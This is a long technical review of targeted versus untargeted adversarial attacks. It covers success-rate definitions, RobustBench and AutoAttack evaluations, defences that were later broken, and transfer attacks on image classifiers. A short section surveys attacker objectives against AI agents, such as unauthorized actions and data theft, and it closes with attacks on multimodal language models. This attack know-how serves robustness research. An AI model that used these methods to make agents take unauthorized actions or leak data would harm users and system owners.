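Dong and colleagues thought earlier authors had tested defences too narrowly. They ran 15 attacks on 16 models, eight trained on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. Every attack except DeepFool, which looks for the nearest wrong label, could be run as either targeted or indiscriminate. For the targeted tests, they chose each image's target label uniformly at random from the wrong labels.

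They calculated the two success rates differently:

- Untargeted: the number of images that the model labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, divided by the number it labelled correctly before.
- Targeted: the number of images that received their target label, divided by the number of all images.

The targeted rate therefore includes images that the model had already got wrong. One of the CIFAR-10 models mislabelled 33.7% of the unaltered images. About one in nine of those mistakes would match a random target by chance, so with no attack the targeted success rate would be around 3.7% and the untargeted rate would be zero. Someone who compared the two at a very small budget might conclude that the targeted attack was easier.

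Dong and colleagues also plotted the models' accuracy under targeted attacks, and these plots are easy to misread. If an attacker wants a cat labelled as a ship and the model labels it as a dog, the attack fails but still lowers the model's accuracy, as it would in an untargeted test. Only the success rate measures how often the attacker gets the chosen label.

Even a benchmark that included both targeted and untargeted attacks made the untargeted results much easier to quote. For reasons of space, most of the untargeted results are in the body of the benchmark's paper and the targeted ones are in an appendix. Its exact percentages for CIFAR-10 are for untargeted attacks only, so a reader who wants a targeted figure has to estimate it from a curve.

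Results for a single goal can also differ greatly depending on the attack. With a budget of 8/255, ADP, a defence that combines three networks, had an accuracy of 56.0% against FGSM, an attack that changes the image in one step. Its accuracy was 2.4% against NATTACK, which makes many queries and uses the model's scores to improve the changes. Madry and colleagues' network also scored 56.0% against FGSM, but its accuracy never fell below 48.3% under any attack in the comparison. An author who tested both defences only against FGSM could have reported that they were equally robust.

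The best of the eight models used a training method called TRADES, and its lowest accuracy was 55.8%. RobustBench lists two networks that appear to be the same ones, with accuracies of 53.08% for TRADES and 44.04% for Madry and colleagues, so the 2019 attacks probably missed some changes that would have worked.

The ranking of the models can also depend on the budget. Under attacks with full access to the models, TRADES was the more accurate of the two at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) but the less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255). Dong and colleagues therefore advised researchers to publish curves over a range of budgets. A single figure from their benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing the goal, the attack and the budget.

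### Why benchmarks accept any wrong label

An untargeted test is convenient for the people who run a benchmark. They don't have to choose which label the attacker wants, which would be arbitrary for pictures of frogs and lorries that no real attacker cares about. They also get one number for each model, so they can rank the models.

Testing every target would also take far more computing. Dong and colleagues used 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from ImageNet. Running one attack per wrong label on every image would have taken 90,000 runs on CIFAR-10 and 999,000 on ImageNet, compared with 10,000 and 1,000 for an untargeted attack, which can produce any wrong label. Choosing one random target per image takes no more runs than an untargeted attack, but on ImageNet it leaves 998 wrong labels untested for each image.

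The untargeted test is also the cautious choice for a defender, because a model that resists every wrong label resists the one the attacker wants. RobustBench lists four published defences, from 2019 and 2020, whose lowest known accuracy is under 2%, and a targeted test might have made some of them look better than they were.

However, the same test is easier for attacks to pass, because they don't have to produce a chosen label. It is the harder test for defences, so authors who borrow the protocol from papers on defences end up evaluating their own attacks leniently.

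Untargeted attacks are particularly easy on ImageNet, where mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as a success. CIFAR-10's classes are further apart, but a cat labelled as a dog still counts as much as a cat labelled as a ship. Two defended ImageNet models could therefore have the same robust accuracy even if attacks made one confuse only similar breeds and made the other label dogs as vehicles. Testers could group similar labels and count only errors between groups. This would be stricter on attacks than the usual untargeted test, and testers still wouldn't have to choose a target.

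Training a model to resist every error also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images, which RobustBench's main score doesn't include. Bunzel compared 184 of the defended models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. On unaltered images, the defended models were less accurate by an average of 3.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget, 7.6 on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Zhang and Evans's experiments suggest that an owner who fears only a few mistakes might lose less accuracy by training the model to resist only those, but such a model could do badly on RobustBench because its other errors would count in full. Bunzel's comparison can't show how much less accuracy the owner would lose, since it includes no models trained only against chosen mistakes.

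### Papers that chose a label

Some of the best-known early papers used targeted attacks. In 2013 Szegedy and others searched for the smallest change to an input that would produce a chosen label. Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attacks were also targeted, as were the 2018 attacks on ImageNet defences by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner.

These authors were proposing or demonstrating attacks, so the targeted test was the harder one for them. The attack goal a paper reports may therefore depend partly on whether its authors want to show that something can be broken or that it can't. A count of targeted and untargeted papers would not show this unless it separated attacks from defences.

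### A survey of 164 attacks

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, collected enough papers to make such a count for attacks on image classifiers whose parameters the attacker cannot read. They searched major security, machine-learning and computer-vision conferences from 2014 to 2023, then followed references and citations, and found 164 attacks.

They sorted the attacks by four questions:

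- Can the attacker send queries to the model before making the final attempt?
- How much does the model return for each query: a label, the scores of the top few labels, or all the scores?
- How closely do the attacker's own data resemble the model's training data?
- Does the attacker have enough data to train a useful substitute model?

All four are about the attacker's access and resources. Dong and colleagues had described a threat model as a combination of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Suya and colleagues define targeted and untargeted attacks at the start of their paper but don't sort by them, so their classification can't show how many of the 164 attacks were of each kind.

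According to Suya and colleagues, researchers usually ran untargeted transfer attacks for 10 steps, but so few papers had evaluated targeted ones that there was no standard number for them. They started with 40 steps, the number used in one of those few papers, but some attacks needed more. The targeted success rate of one attack, MIDI-FGSM, rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough. Some targeted results in the literature may therefore be too low because researchers stopped the attacks too early.

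Suya and colleagues also argue that the untargeted test was no longer useful for comparing these attacks, because almost all of them succeeded nearly 100% of the time against undefended models when given a large enough budget. Against a model trained to resist attacks, the best and worst attacks differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Suya and colleagues recommend that authors add harder tests, including targeted attacks, smaller budgets and defended models.

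This is reasonable evidence that untargeted results were more common for transfer attacks on image classifiers, though it gives no proportion. It doesn't cover attacks with full access to the model, or other kinds of system such as malware detectors. The claim about benchmarks is better supported, because RobustBench scores only untargeted robustness and Dong and colleagues gave exact figures only for untargeted attacks. Neither the benchmarks nor the survey shows what share of all papers on adversarial machine learning used each goal.

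### Papers on AI agents

Researchers who study AI agents more often describe an attacker with a specific goal. An agent here is a language model that plans a task, uses tools such as a web browser or an email account, and adjusts its next step to the results. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers on the uses of agents in security, the threats to agents and the defences. Of the papers on threats, 79 state the attacker's objective.

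| Attacker's objective | Papers | Share of the 79 |
|---|---|---|
| An unauthorized action | 52 | 65.8% |
| Data theft | 37 | 46.8% |
| Financial harm | 28 | 35.4% |
| Denial of service | 14 | 17.7% |

The shares add up to about 166% because one paper can state several objectives. The counts for unauthorized actions and data theft together exceed the total of 79 papers by ten, so at least ten papers must include both. A single attack can also fit several categories. If an attacker gets an agent to email a company's customer list to a stranger, the agent has taken an unauthorized action and the attacker has stolen data. If the list includes card numbers, the customers may also lose money.

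Of the four objectives, denial of service is an availability goal and the other three resemble the goal of a jailbreak, so none is simply "any wrong output". Most errors would not achieve a jailbreak-like goal, but many different outputs would. For example, a thief who wants the customer list may not care whether the agent emails it, posts it on a website or copies it into a shared file.

The 79 papers record what researchers assumed an attacker would want, so they can't show what real attackers do. The sample also excludes papers that gave no objective. Shahriar and colleagues found that tests of agents have few comparable measures apart from attack success rate. Many benchmarks test attacks that arrive through the user's request or a tool's reply, but few test messages passed between agents. Two papers may both report how often an attacker obtained an unauthorized action, even if one tested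 a single harmless tool call and the other a bank transfer that took several steps.

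## Experiments with full access to the model

Success rates are easier to interpret when testers can read a model's parameters, because they can then search systematically for harmful changes. They would learn little about the worst case from random testing. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

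A good untargeted test may aim at one chosen label after another, as some of the RobustBench scores showed. Separating the goal that an attack algorithm optimizes from the goal that testers use to judge the result helps explain why this works.

### What the algorithm optimizes and what testers count

A tester wants to know whether any permitted change to an image makes the model mislabel it. An algorithm can't search for such a change by following the gradient of the label itself, because a tiny change to an image hardly ever flips its label. Attack algorithms therefore try to increase a surrogate loss, a substitute quantity computed from the scores z that the model gives to the labels.

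The most common method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the original image or at a random point nearby, takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, moves the image back inside the perturbation budget if the step went outside, and repeats. Testers often add restarts, which are further runs from other random starting points.

Two losses are common in untargeted attacks. Both push down the score of the correct label y relative to the others:

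- cross-entropy: −z_y + log(sum over all labels i of e^(z_i));
- margin, which is Biggio and Roli's expression for a generic error: −z_y + max over i ≠ y of z_i.

A targeted attack can instead maximize z_t − z_y, which pushes up the score of the chosen label t.

Testers can score an attack as targeted or untargeted, whichever loss the algorithm used, so an attack that misses its chosen label may still count as an untargeted success.

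### Distances to the easiest, a random and the hardest label

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen label, without setting a limit on its size. They minimized the size of the change plus a constant times a penalty, which is zero once the chosen label has the highest score. The best of the seven penalties they tried produced changes about a third the size of those produced by the worst, cross-entropy, which earlier authors had suggested most often.

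The table gives the average size of the changes for networks with no defence. The ℓ2 distances are for pixel values between 0 and 1. For ImageNet, the "easiest" column shows results for an untargeted attack, and the "hardest" column shows results for a targeted attack towards the label to which the network gave the lowest probability.

| Images | Measure | Easiest wrong label | Random wrong label | Hardest wrong label |
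|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ2 distance | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 distance | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 distance | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| MNIST | Pixels changed | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels changed | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| ImageNet | Pixels changed | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

These attacks succeeded on every image. The hardest label was about twice as far away as the easiest on MNIST, three times as far on CIFAR-10 and seven times as far on ImageNet. On ImageNet, reaching the hardest label also meant changing over a hundred times as many pixels as reaching the easiest. Each ImageNet image has 999 wrong labels, so an untargeted attacker is likely to find one very close by, while some of the others are very far away.

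On ImageNet, an attack that changes the image in a single step always produced some wrong label, but it produced a randomly chosen label only 2% of the time and never produced the least likely one. A version that takes many small steps achieved these three goals 100%, 99% and 98% of the time, respectively. A tester who had only the single-step attack might have wrongly concluded that the network resisted targeted attacks.

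Algorithms built for untargeted attacks didn't always find the nearest wrong label. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.85, five times as much as Carlini and Wagner needed when they targeted every wrong label and kept the closest result. They describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way to find that result.

They also used their attacks on defensive distillation, a training method that had reportedly cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. Their targeted attacks succeeded every time. Distillation had made the scores about a hundred times larger, so the gradients that earlier attacks relied on were often rounded to zero, and those attacks couldn't find the changes that would still fool the network.

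### Why aiming at each label finds more errors

In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) developed the method of trying every label into an attack called MultiTargeted, which was used to compute some of the RobustBench scores. It runs ordinary PGD, but each restart maximizes z_t − z_y for a different wrong label t.

They explain the advantage with a model that has three labels and takes a single number as input. The attacker can change that number by up to 1 in either direction. If δ is the change, label A trails the correct label by 1 − 0.8δ and label B trails it by 1 + 1.2δ (the numbers here are only for illustration). Increasing the input by 1 leaves A 0.2 behind the correct label, so the model still answers correctly. Decreasing it by 1 puts B 0.2 ahead, which causes an error.

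The margin loss uses whichever wrong label is closer at the moment. If PGD starts to the right of the original input, A is closer, so the algorithm keeps moving right until it gets stuck at the edge of the budget. It finds the error only if it starts on the left. With random starts, the chance of success is 50% for one run and 75% for two. MultiTargeted aims one run at A and one at B, and the run aimed at B always succeeds.

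The same reasoning holds for any linear classifier if the set of permitted changes is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The margin loss is the highest of several flat slopes, so it can have valleys, and the uphill direction depends on which side of a valley the search starts. The loss for a single target has no valleys because it has only one slope. Gowal and colleagues proved that trying each wrong label once as the target finds the best possible attack.

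They also generated a million random linear classifiers with three labels. Where an attack was possible, PGD with two restarts succeeded on 96.16% of inputs, but on only 92.39% when just one wrong label was within reach. This makes defences harder to test, because ordinary untargeted search is least reliable when few labels are within reach, as is the case with a good defence.

Neural networks aren't linear, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases in which either MultiTargeted or PGD did better. They expected MultiTargeted to work well on networks trained against attacks, because such networks tend to behave almost linearly close to each image. They compared the two methods using the same amount of computation for each. On CIFAR-10, MultiTargeted reduced the accuracy of Madry and colleagues' network to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for PGD. On the TRADES network, the figures were 53.07%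 and 53.70%. On MNIST, where Madry and colleagues' network is much less linear, PGD did slightly better, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted.

The differences are small, but they can affect comparisons between defences. Gowal and colleagues tested two ImageNet networks from Xie and others, both trained against attacks with random targets. One had extra layers to remove noise. Xie and others had found that the network with these layers resisted random targets better. The networks also appeared to differ under untargeted PGD, but they were about equally robust under MultiTargeted. These results can all be true if the extra layers reduced the number of labels an attacker could reach on each image without protecting many more images completely.

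### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built targeted searches into AutoAttack, the set of attacks that RobustBench later adopted. It has four parts:

1. An untargeted PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss. It adjusts its own step size, starting with large steps and halving them when progress stalls.
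2. The same algorithm with a targeted loss, run once for each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two labels, run against the same nine labels.
4. Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses only the model's scores, with up to 5,000 queries.

On CIFAR-10, nine targets cover all the wrong labels. On ImageNet, they leave out 990 wrong labels, but those labels start with lower scores and will usually be harder to reach.

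The second part uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Its untargeted form is

−(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a hundred leaves this ratio unchanged, so a model can't defeat the attack simply by having very large scores, as defensive distillation had done to earlier attacks. The targeted form is

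−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2).

It needs at least four labels, so it couldn't be used on a two-label spam filter.

One reason for targeting FAB was that the untargeted version has to compute the gradient for every label at each step, which is impractical with 100 or 1,000 labels. The other reason was that targeting worked better. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted DLR attack gave a lower untargeted robust accuracy than the untargeted one for 35 of 36 models, and targeted FAB did so for 29 of 32. MNIST was again the exception, with targeted DLR doing better on only two of nine models and targeted FAB on one of nine.

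The targeted attacks had a slight advantage in this comparison because they had nine runs per image and the untargeted attacks had five, which may explain part of the gap. On Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, targeted attacks lowered accuracy by 1.75 points more than untargeted ones did. The difference was only 0.46 points in Gowal and colleagues' tests, where both methods had the same, much larger amount of computing.

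The results also show that changing the loss and choosing a target are separate improvements. The table gives the accuracy of four defended CIFAR-10 networks, one from Madry and colleagues and three from 2020 by Pang and others, Kim and Wang, and Xiao and others. The cross-entropy attack ran only once per image.

| Network | Untargeted, cross-entropy | Untargeted, DLR | Targeted, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
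| Madry and colleagues | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| Pang and others | 89.48% | 0.49% | 0.00% |
| Kim and Wang | 56.64% | 48.41% | 35.93% |
| Xiao and others | 39.99% | 31.27% | 32.34% |

Pang and others' defence collapsed against an untargeted attack once the loss changed. Targeting lowered the accuracy of Kim and Wang's defence by another 12.5 percentage points. It didn't help against Xiao and others' defence, whose accuracy was lowest, at 20.44%, against Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

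Combining losses can strengthen an attack even if none of them has a target. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that switching from cross-entropy to another untargeted loss partway through a run lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 to 1.39 points on average. Some of the benefit of trying nine targets may therefore come simply from searching in nine different ways.

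Croce and Hein tested 49 models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. Later work suggests that a simple untargeted search can get close to AutoAttack if it runs long enough. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) report in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that untargeted PGD with a fixed step size typically comes within 1% of AutoAttack's figure on ImageNet. They recommend thousands of steps for difficult images, and save most of the computing by stopping when the search enters a loop. Croce and Hein's runs had only 100 steps, and on one ImageNet network their cross-entropy attack left robust accuracy 3.4 points higher than the full set of attacks did.

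### Adversarial Logit Pairing

A test with chosen labels can also make a defence look far better than it is. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed ALP, which trains a network to give similar scores to an image and its attacked version. The paper reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against white-box attacks with a budget of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for ordinary training on attacked images and 1.5% for the best earlier defence.

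All of their ImageNet attacks were targeted, at either a random label or the least likely one, and ran for at most 10 steps. They also used targeted attacks to make the training examples. Their reason was the one Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had given, that confusing two similar breeds of dog means little. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) replied that this was advice for evaluating attacks and didn't justify testing a defence against targeted attacks alone.

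When they tested a network that Kannan and colleagues had released, however, the main problem was the number of attack steps. Raising it from 20 to 100 in the original evaluation code was enough to reduce accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, attacks aimed at random labels succeeded 98.6% of the time and reduced accuracy to 0.6%. Untargeted attacks reduced it to 0.1%.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested another released network, which Kannan and colleagues had adapted to Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The table combines the results, all at a budget of 16/255.

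| Network trained with ALP | Attack aimed at | Length of search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unreleased | Random or least likely label | Up to 10 steps | 27.9% |
| ImageNet, released | Random label | Up to 1,000 steps | 0.6% |
| ImageNet, released | Any wrong label | Up to 1,000 steps | 0.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released | Random label | 10 steps | 31.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released | Random label | 400 steps | 10.0% |
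| Tiny ImageNet, released | Random label | 400 steps, 100 restarts | 3.6% |

Weak optimization therefore accounts for nearly all of the failure. On ImageNet, changing the goal lowered the accuracy by only half a point once the search was long enough. The first row is not strictly comparable with the next two, because Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from different networks. Mosbach and colleagues also note that the released ImageNet network had been trained only on clean images, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended a mixture of clean and attacked images. The Tiny ImageNet rows are comparable because they use the same network and goal, and the accuracy still falls by 28 points.

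The choice of target may still have made the weak search's results look more convincing. After 10 steps, the Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy was 31.8% against random targets and 38.3% against the least likely label. After the longest search, the figures were 3.6% and 4.2%. Distant labels take longer to reach, so a search that stops early overstates robustness most when the target is distant.

Untargeted tests can fail in the same way. Logit squeezing, a method from the same paper that penalizes large scores and takes less computation, appeared to keep 70.6% accuracy on MNIST under a standard untargeted attack. Mosbach and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 5.0% by taking more and larger steps and using 10,000 restarts.

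The attack's goal also matters when defenders create training examples, though the evidence is mixed. Mosbach and colleagues trained Tiny ImageNet networks on half clean and half attacked images. Against attacks aimed at random labels, the network trained on untargeted attacks was 17.9% accurate, and the one trained on attacks aimed at the least likely label was 9.4% accurate. When all the training images were attacked, the order reversed, with 12.5% for untargeted training and 16.3% for least-likely-label training. But the untargeted attacks had damaged training so badly that the network trained on them classified only 19.6% of clean images correctly.

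ALP did help somewhat when combined with training on attacked images. In the same tests, it added 0.2 to 4.1 points, far less than the 24 points Kannan and colleagues had reported, and reduced ordinary accuracy somewhat.

### Two meanings of "stronger"

In *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, Lindqvist (2021) reports that Carlini and Wagner said targeted attacks were stronger than untargeted ones, while Kurakin and others found in 2018 that even the hardest targeted attacks were much weaker. Lindqvist tested both kinds on undefended networks and agreed with Kurakin and others. A PGD attack aimed at random labels left a CIFAR-10 network with 44.9% accuracy, and an untargeted PGD attack left it with 10.9%.

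Carlini and Wagner and Lindqvist use "stronger" differently. Carlini and Wagner call an attack stronger if it can do more, and producing a chosen label is harder than producing any wrong one. Lindqvist calls an attack stronger if it causes more errors, which the easier goal does within a fixed budget. Both claims can be true of the same network. Engstrom and colleagues had already made this point in 2018, when they wrote that targeted attacks are the stronger kind of attack, but that resistance to them alone is the weaker kind of defence.

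Some of Lindqvist's figures probably come from a targeted attack that wasn't working properly. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, aimed at random labels, left the CIFAR-10 network with 84.0% accuracy, compared with 84.3% before the attack. A version that allows larger changes raised it to 85.7%. Carlini and Wagner had reported that the attack reached random labels on every CIFAR-10 image they tried. Because the target is always a wrong label, that result would put the accuracy at zero. The networks were different, but neither had a defence. If the attack wasn't working in Lindqvist's experiment, the 84.0% doesn't show how hard it is to make a network give a particular wrong label.

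### Defences that add extra labels

Based on this comparison, Lindqvist used untargeted attacks to evaluate a new defence, Target Training. It adds a duplicate of every label, so a network for ten classes has 20 outputs. During training, each image appears once with its real label and once with the duplicate. When the network is in use, a final layer adds the probabilities of each label and its duplicate.

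The defense was meant to lead attacks that look for the smallest change to a harmless result. The defended CIFAR-10 network had 84.8% accuracy against Carlini and Wagner's untargeted ℓ2 attack, slightly more than an ordinary network has without an attack. But a version trained on PGD examples had only 7.1% accuracy against untargeted PGD, which uses its whole budget instead of minimizing the change. The high accuracy therefore depends on how one kind of attack searches, and the network is not robust in general.

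Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, also doubled the number of labels in their defence, DUCAT. They train the network to favour the real label for a clean image and a matching "dummy" label for an attacked one, with some weight on both labels in each case. If the network outputs a dummy label, the system replaces it with the real one. When Wang and colleagues separated the two kinds of label completely, the network did very well against the 10-step PGD attack used in training but very badly against AutoAttack.

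The main comparison tested DUCAT against AutoAttack, which is indiscriminate, and further tests used targeted attacks. Adding DUCAT to the usual training on attacked images raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%, and accuracy on clean images from 82.92% to 88.81%. The gains under AutoAttack were smaller with TRADES, from 47.62% to 48.17%, and with the usual training on CIFAR-100, from 25.02% to 25.20%.

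Extra labels make errors harder to define. If an attack moves a picture of a frog from "frog" to "dummy frog", the network's output has changed, but the user still sees the correct label, "frog". An algorithm that accepts any changed output could stop there, and one that targets the nine highest-scoring alternatives could waste a run on the dummy frog and leave out a harmful label. Wang and colleagues keep the replacement step outside the part of the system through which an attacker computes gradients, and they consider this a further obstacle for real attackers. In a more demanding test of such a defence, the attacker would know about the replacement and target each of the nine other classes in turn, through both its real label and its dummy.

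## Experiments on models the attacker cannot inspect

Most potential attackers of a commercial model have no white-box access to it, but they can still build a transfer attack on a substitute model and try it on the victim model. In early experiments, these attacks often caused the victim to make a mistake but hardly ever made it give the label the attacker had chosen. Newer attacks have narrowed the gap between these two success rates, but the size of the improvement depends on the victim and on what testers count as success.

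### Why mistakes carry over and chosen labels often don't

An untargeted transfer attack succeeds if the victim model gives the image any wrong label, while a targeted one needs the victim to give one particular wrong label. Networks trained on similar images tend to have similar boundaries around the region they label correctly, but the wrong labels they assign beyond those boundaries match much less often.

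Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a dog to get it labelled as a ship. The substitute then scores ship at 5, cat at 3 and dog at 2, while the victim scores cat at 4, ship at 3 and dog at 2. The attack has transferred as an untargeted attack, because both networks mislabel the picture, but not as a targeted one, because only the substitute labels it a ship.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, mapped how five ImageNet networks labelled altered versions of a photograph of an anemone fish. They changed the photograph in two directions at once, one that quickly misled a network called VGG-16 and one chosen at random, and recorded each network's label for every combination. The edges of the region that each network labelled correctly lined up well across the networks. In the direction that misled VGG-16, three closely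 related networks gave the same first wrong label, "orange". Further from the original image, the networks' labels differed.

Each network gave only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across its whole map. An attacker could not have produced any of the other labels with any combination of those two changes. This is only one photograph, but success rates on larger sets of images fit the same explanation.

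### One substitute or several

Liu and colleagues then tested 100 photographs that all five networks labelled correctly. For each photograph, they picked a target label very different in meaning from the true one. They first built each attack on a single network and tried it on the others. Then they built each attack on four networks together and tried it on the fifth, reasoning that a change is more likely to fool another network if it already fools several.

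| Victim | Any wrong label, one substitute | Chosen label, one substitute | Any wrong label, four substitutes | Chosen label, four substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 1–4% | 100% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 1–2% | 99% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 0–3% | 98% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 1–2% | 94% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 1% | 95% | 11% |

With one substitute model, errors transferred to the victim model about 80% of the time on average, and the attacker's chosen labels transferred less than 2% of the time. If the victim's wrong labels were random, they would match the chosen label on about 0.1% of images, so chosen labels may have transferred slightly more often than chance. The test used only 100 photographs, however, so a single photograph accounts for 1%.

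Using four substitute models helped the targeted attacks far more than the untargeted ones, partly because the latter had less room to improve. The targeted attacks also changed the images more, by a root-mean-square of about 30 brightness levels out of 255, compared with about 17 for the untargeted attacks. A limit of 16 levels would rule out typical images of both kinds.

The same paper includes an early test on Clarifai, a commercial service with its own list of labels. These labels often had no exact match in ImageNet, so Liu and colleagues judged by eye whether they were close to the target. For a dogsled image meant to be labelled as a rosehip, Clarifai returned "cherry", "branch" and "fruit". Of the targeted images built using four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the true content, but only 18% received labels close to the target. For images built using VGG-16 alone, the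 figures were 57% and 2%.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

A year later, Google Brain ran a competition at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, with separate tracks for targeted and untargeted attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results. Teams submitted 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 secret images, with budgets between 4/255 and 16/255, and tested the defences on the altered images. They averaged each attack's score over all the defences that processed every image.

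| | Best untargeted attack | Best targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 78.2% | 40.2% |
| Organisers' best baseline | 34.6% | 20.0% |
| Score against the hardest defence | 13.6% | 0% |

The same team won both tracks. Another team's untargeted attack did better than the winner's in the worst case, scoring 34.1% against its hardest defence. But every targeted attack scored zero against at least one defence.

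The 40.2% probably overstates how well targeted attacks transferred. The winners reported no transfer of chosen labels in their own trials, so they aimed at several widely used networks directly. Many of their successes may have been against defences built on those same networks. The team that came second in both tracks concluded that its targeted attack "does not transfer well and is not robust". The team that came third in the targeted track found that attacks built on one network lowered the accuracy of others but almost never made them output the chosen label.

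The untargeted scores could also slightly overstate the attacks' success, because the formula counted every wrong label, including any that a defence would have given to the unaltered image.

The defence track scored defences against targeted and indiscriminate attacks together. Its winner labelled 95.3% of the altered images correctly on average, but some of those images came from targeted attacks, and a targeted attack that fails may leave the correct label in place. Against the attack that hurt it most, the same defence scored 11.8%. The defence with the best worst-case score, 53.6%, ranked 24th on average score.

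Competitors could not query the defences while they built their attacks. An attacker who can query the model under attack can test changes to an image on it until one succeeds. Kurakin and colleagues note that this generally takes much longer per image than using a substitute model, but the attacker does not have to train a substitute first, so it may suit someone who needs only a few images.

### When two models make the same mistake

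Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argued that researchers had exaggerated the danger of transferred attacks. An attacker who can't risk failing, such as someone trying to get past face recognition at an airport, needs to know whether one particular altered image will work, so an average success rate is little use to them.

In these experiments, the attacker had nearly everything except the victim's parameters. The substitute model and the 100 victim models had the same design and training data, and differed only in the random numbers from which training started. On the MNIST digits, with 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 images, the average transfer rate was 0.08 for untargeted attacks and 0.02 for targeted ones. On CIFAR-10, with 100 images, the rates were 0.36 and 0.23.

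Katzir and Elovici used "targeted" in an unusual sense, counting a success when the victim gave the same wrong label as the substitute, whichever label that was. The 0.02 is therefore not the success rate of an attacker who had picked a label in advance. When both models made a mistake, they made the same one about 25% of the time for the digits and 64% for CIFAR-10. If the victims had chosen among the nine wrong labels at random, they would have matched the substitute 11% of the time.

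The untargeted rates are much lower than those Liu and colleagues measured five years earlier. A likely reason is that the method leaves each altered image very close to the edge of the region that the substitute labels correctly, where a small difference between models can undo the attack. The type of victim also mattered, as the average untargeted rate for the digits rose from 0.08 to 0.74 when the victims were random forests, which combine many decision trees.

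Their evidence on prediction is stronger. They built matching attacks on two CIFAR-10 substitutes that differed only in their random starting numbers, and checked whether both attacks in each pair had the same result on each victim. The untargeted results agreed 80% of the time, mostly because both attacks had failed. When they left out the images that fooled no victim, agreement fell to 27%, and to 14% for matching labels. An attacker who tests an image on a substitute may therefore learn little about whether that image will work on the victim.

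This should worry the airport attacker, but it matters less to someone who can keep trying. That person would do better with many different images than with many altered versions of one, because versions of the same image are not independent attempts. On the digits, the untargeted rate had a standard deviation of 0.02 among versions of the same image, compared with 0.18 overall.

### Judging a description

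Recent transfer attacks are often aimed at multimodal language models, which take images and text and reply in text. These models have no fixed list of labels, so the attacker picks a target image and tries to alter another image so that the model describes the altered image as if it were the target.

Testers usually ask the victim model to describe the original, the target and the altered image. Another language model then rates how similar two descriptions are in meaning, from 0 to 1. A targeted attack succeeds if the description of the altered image is similar enough to that of the target. An untargeted attack succeeds if the description of the altered image is no longer similar enough to that of the original.

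Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, print the scale they gave the judge, following earlier studies:

- 1.0: nearly identical in meaning;
- 0.8 to 0.9: the same subject with highly related descriptions;
- 0.7 to 0.8: the same subject and core meaning;
- 0.5 to 0.7: the same subject, seen differently or with details missing;
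- 0.3 to 0.5: related but not highly similar;
- 0.0 to 0.2: completely different subjects, or unrelated.

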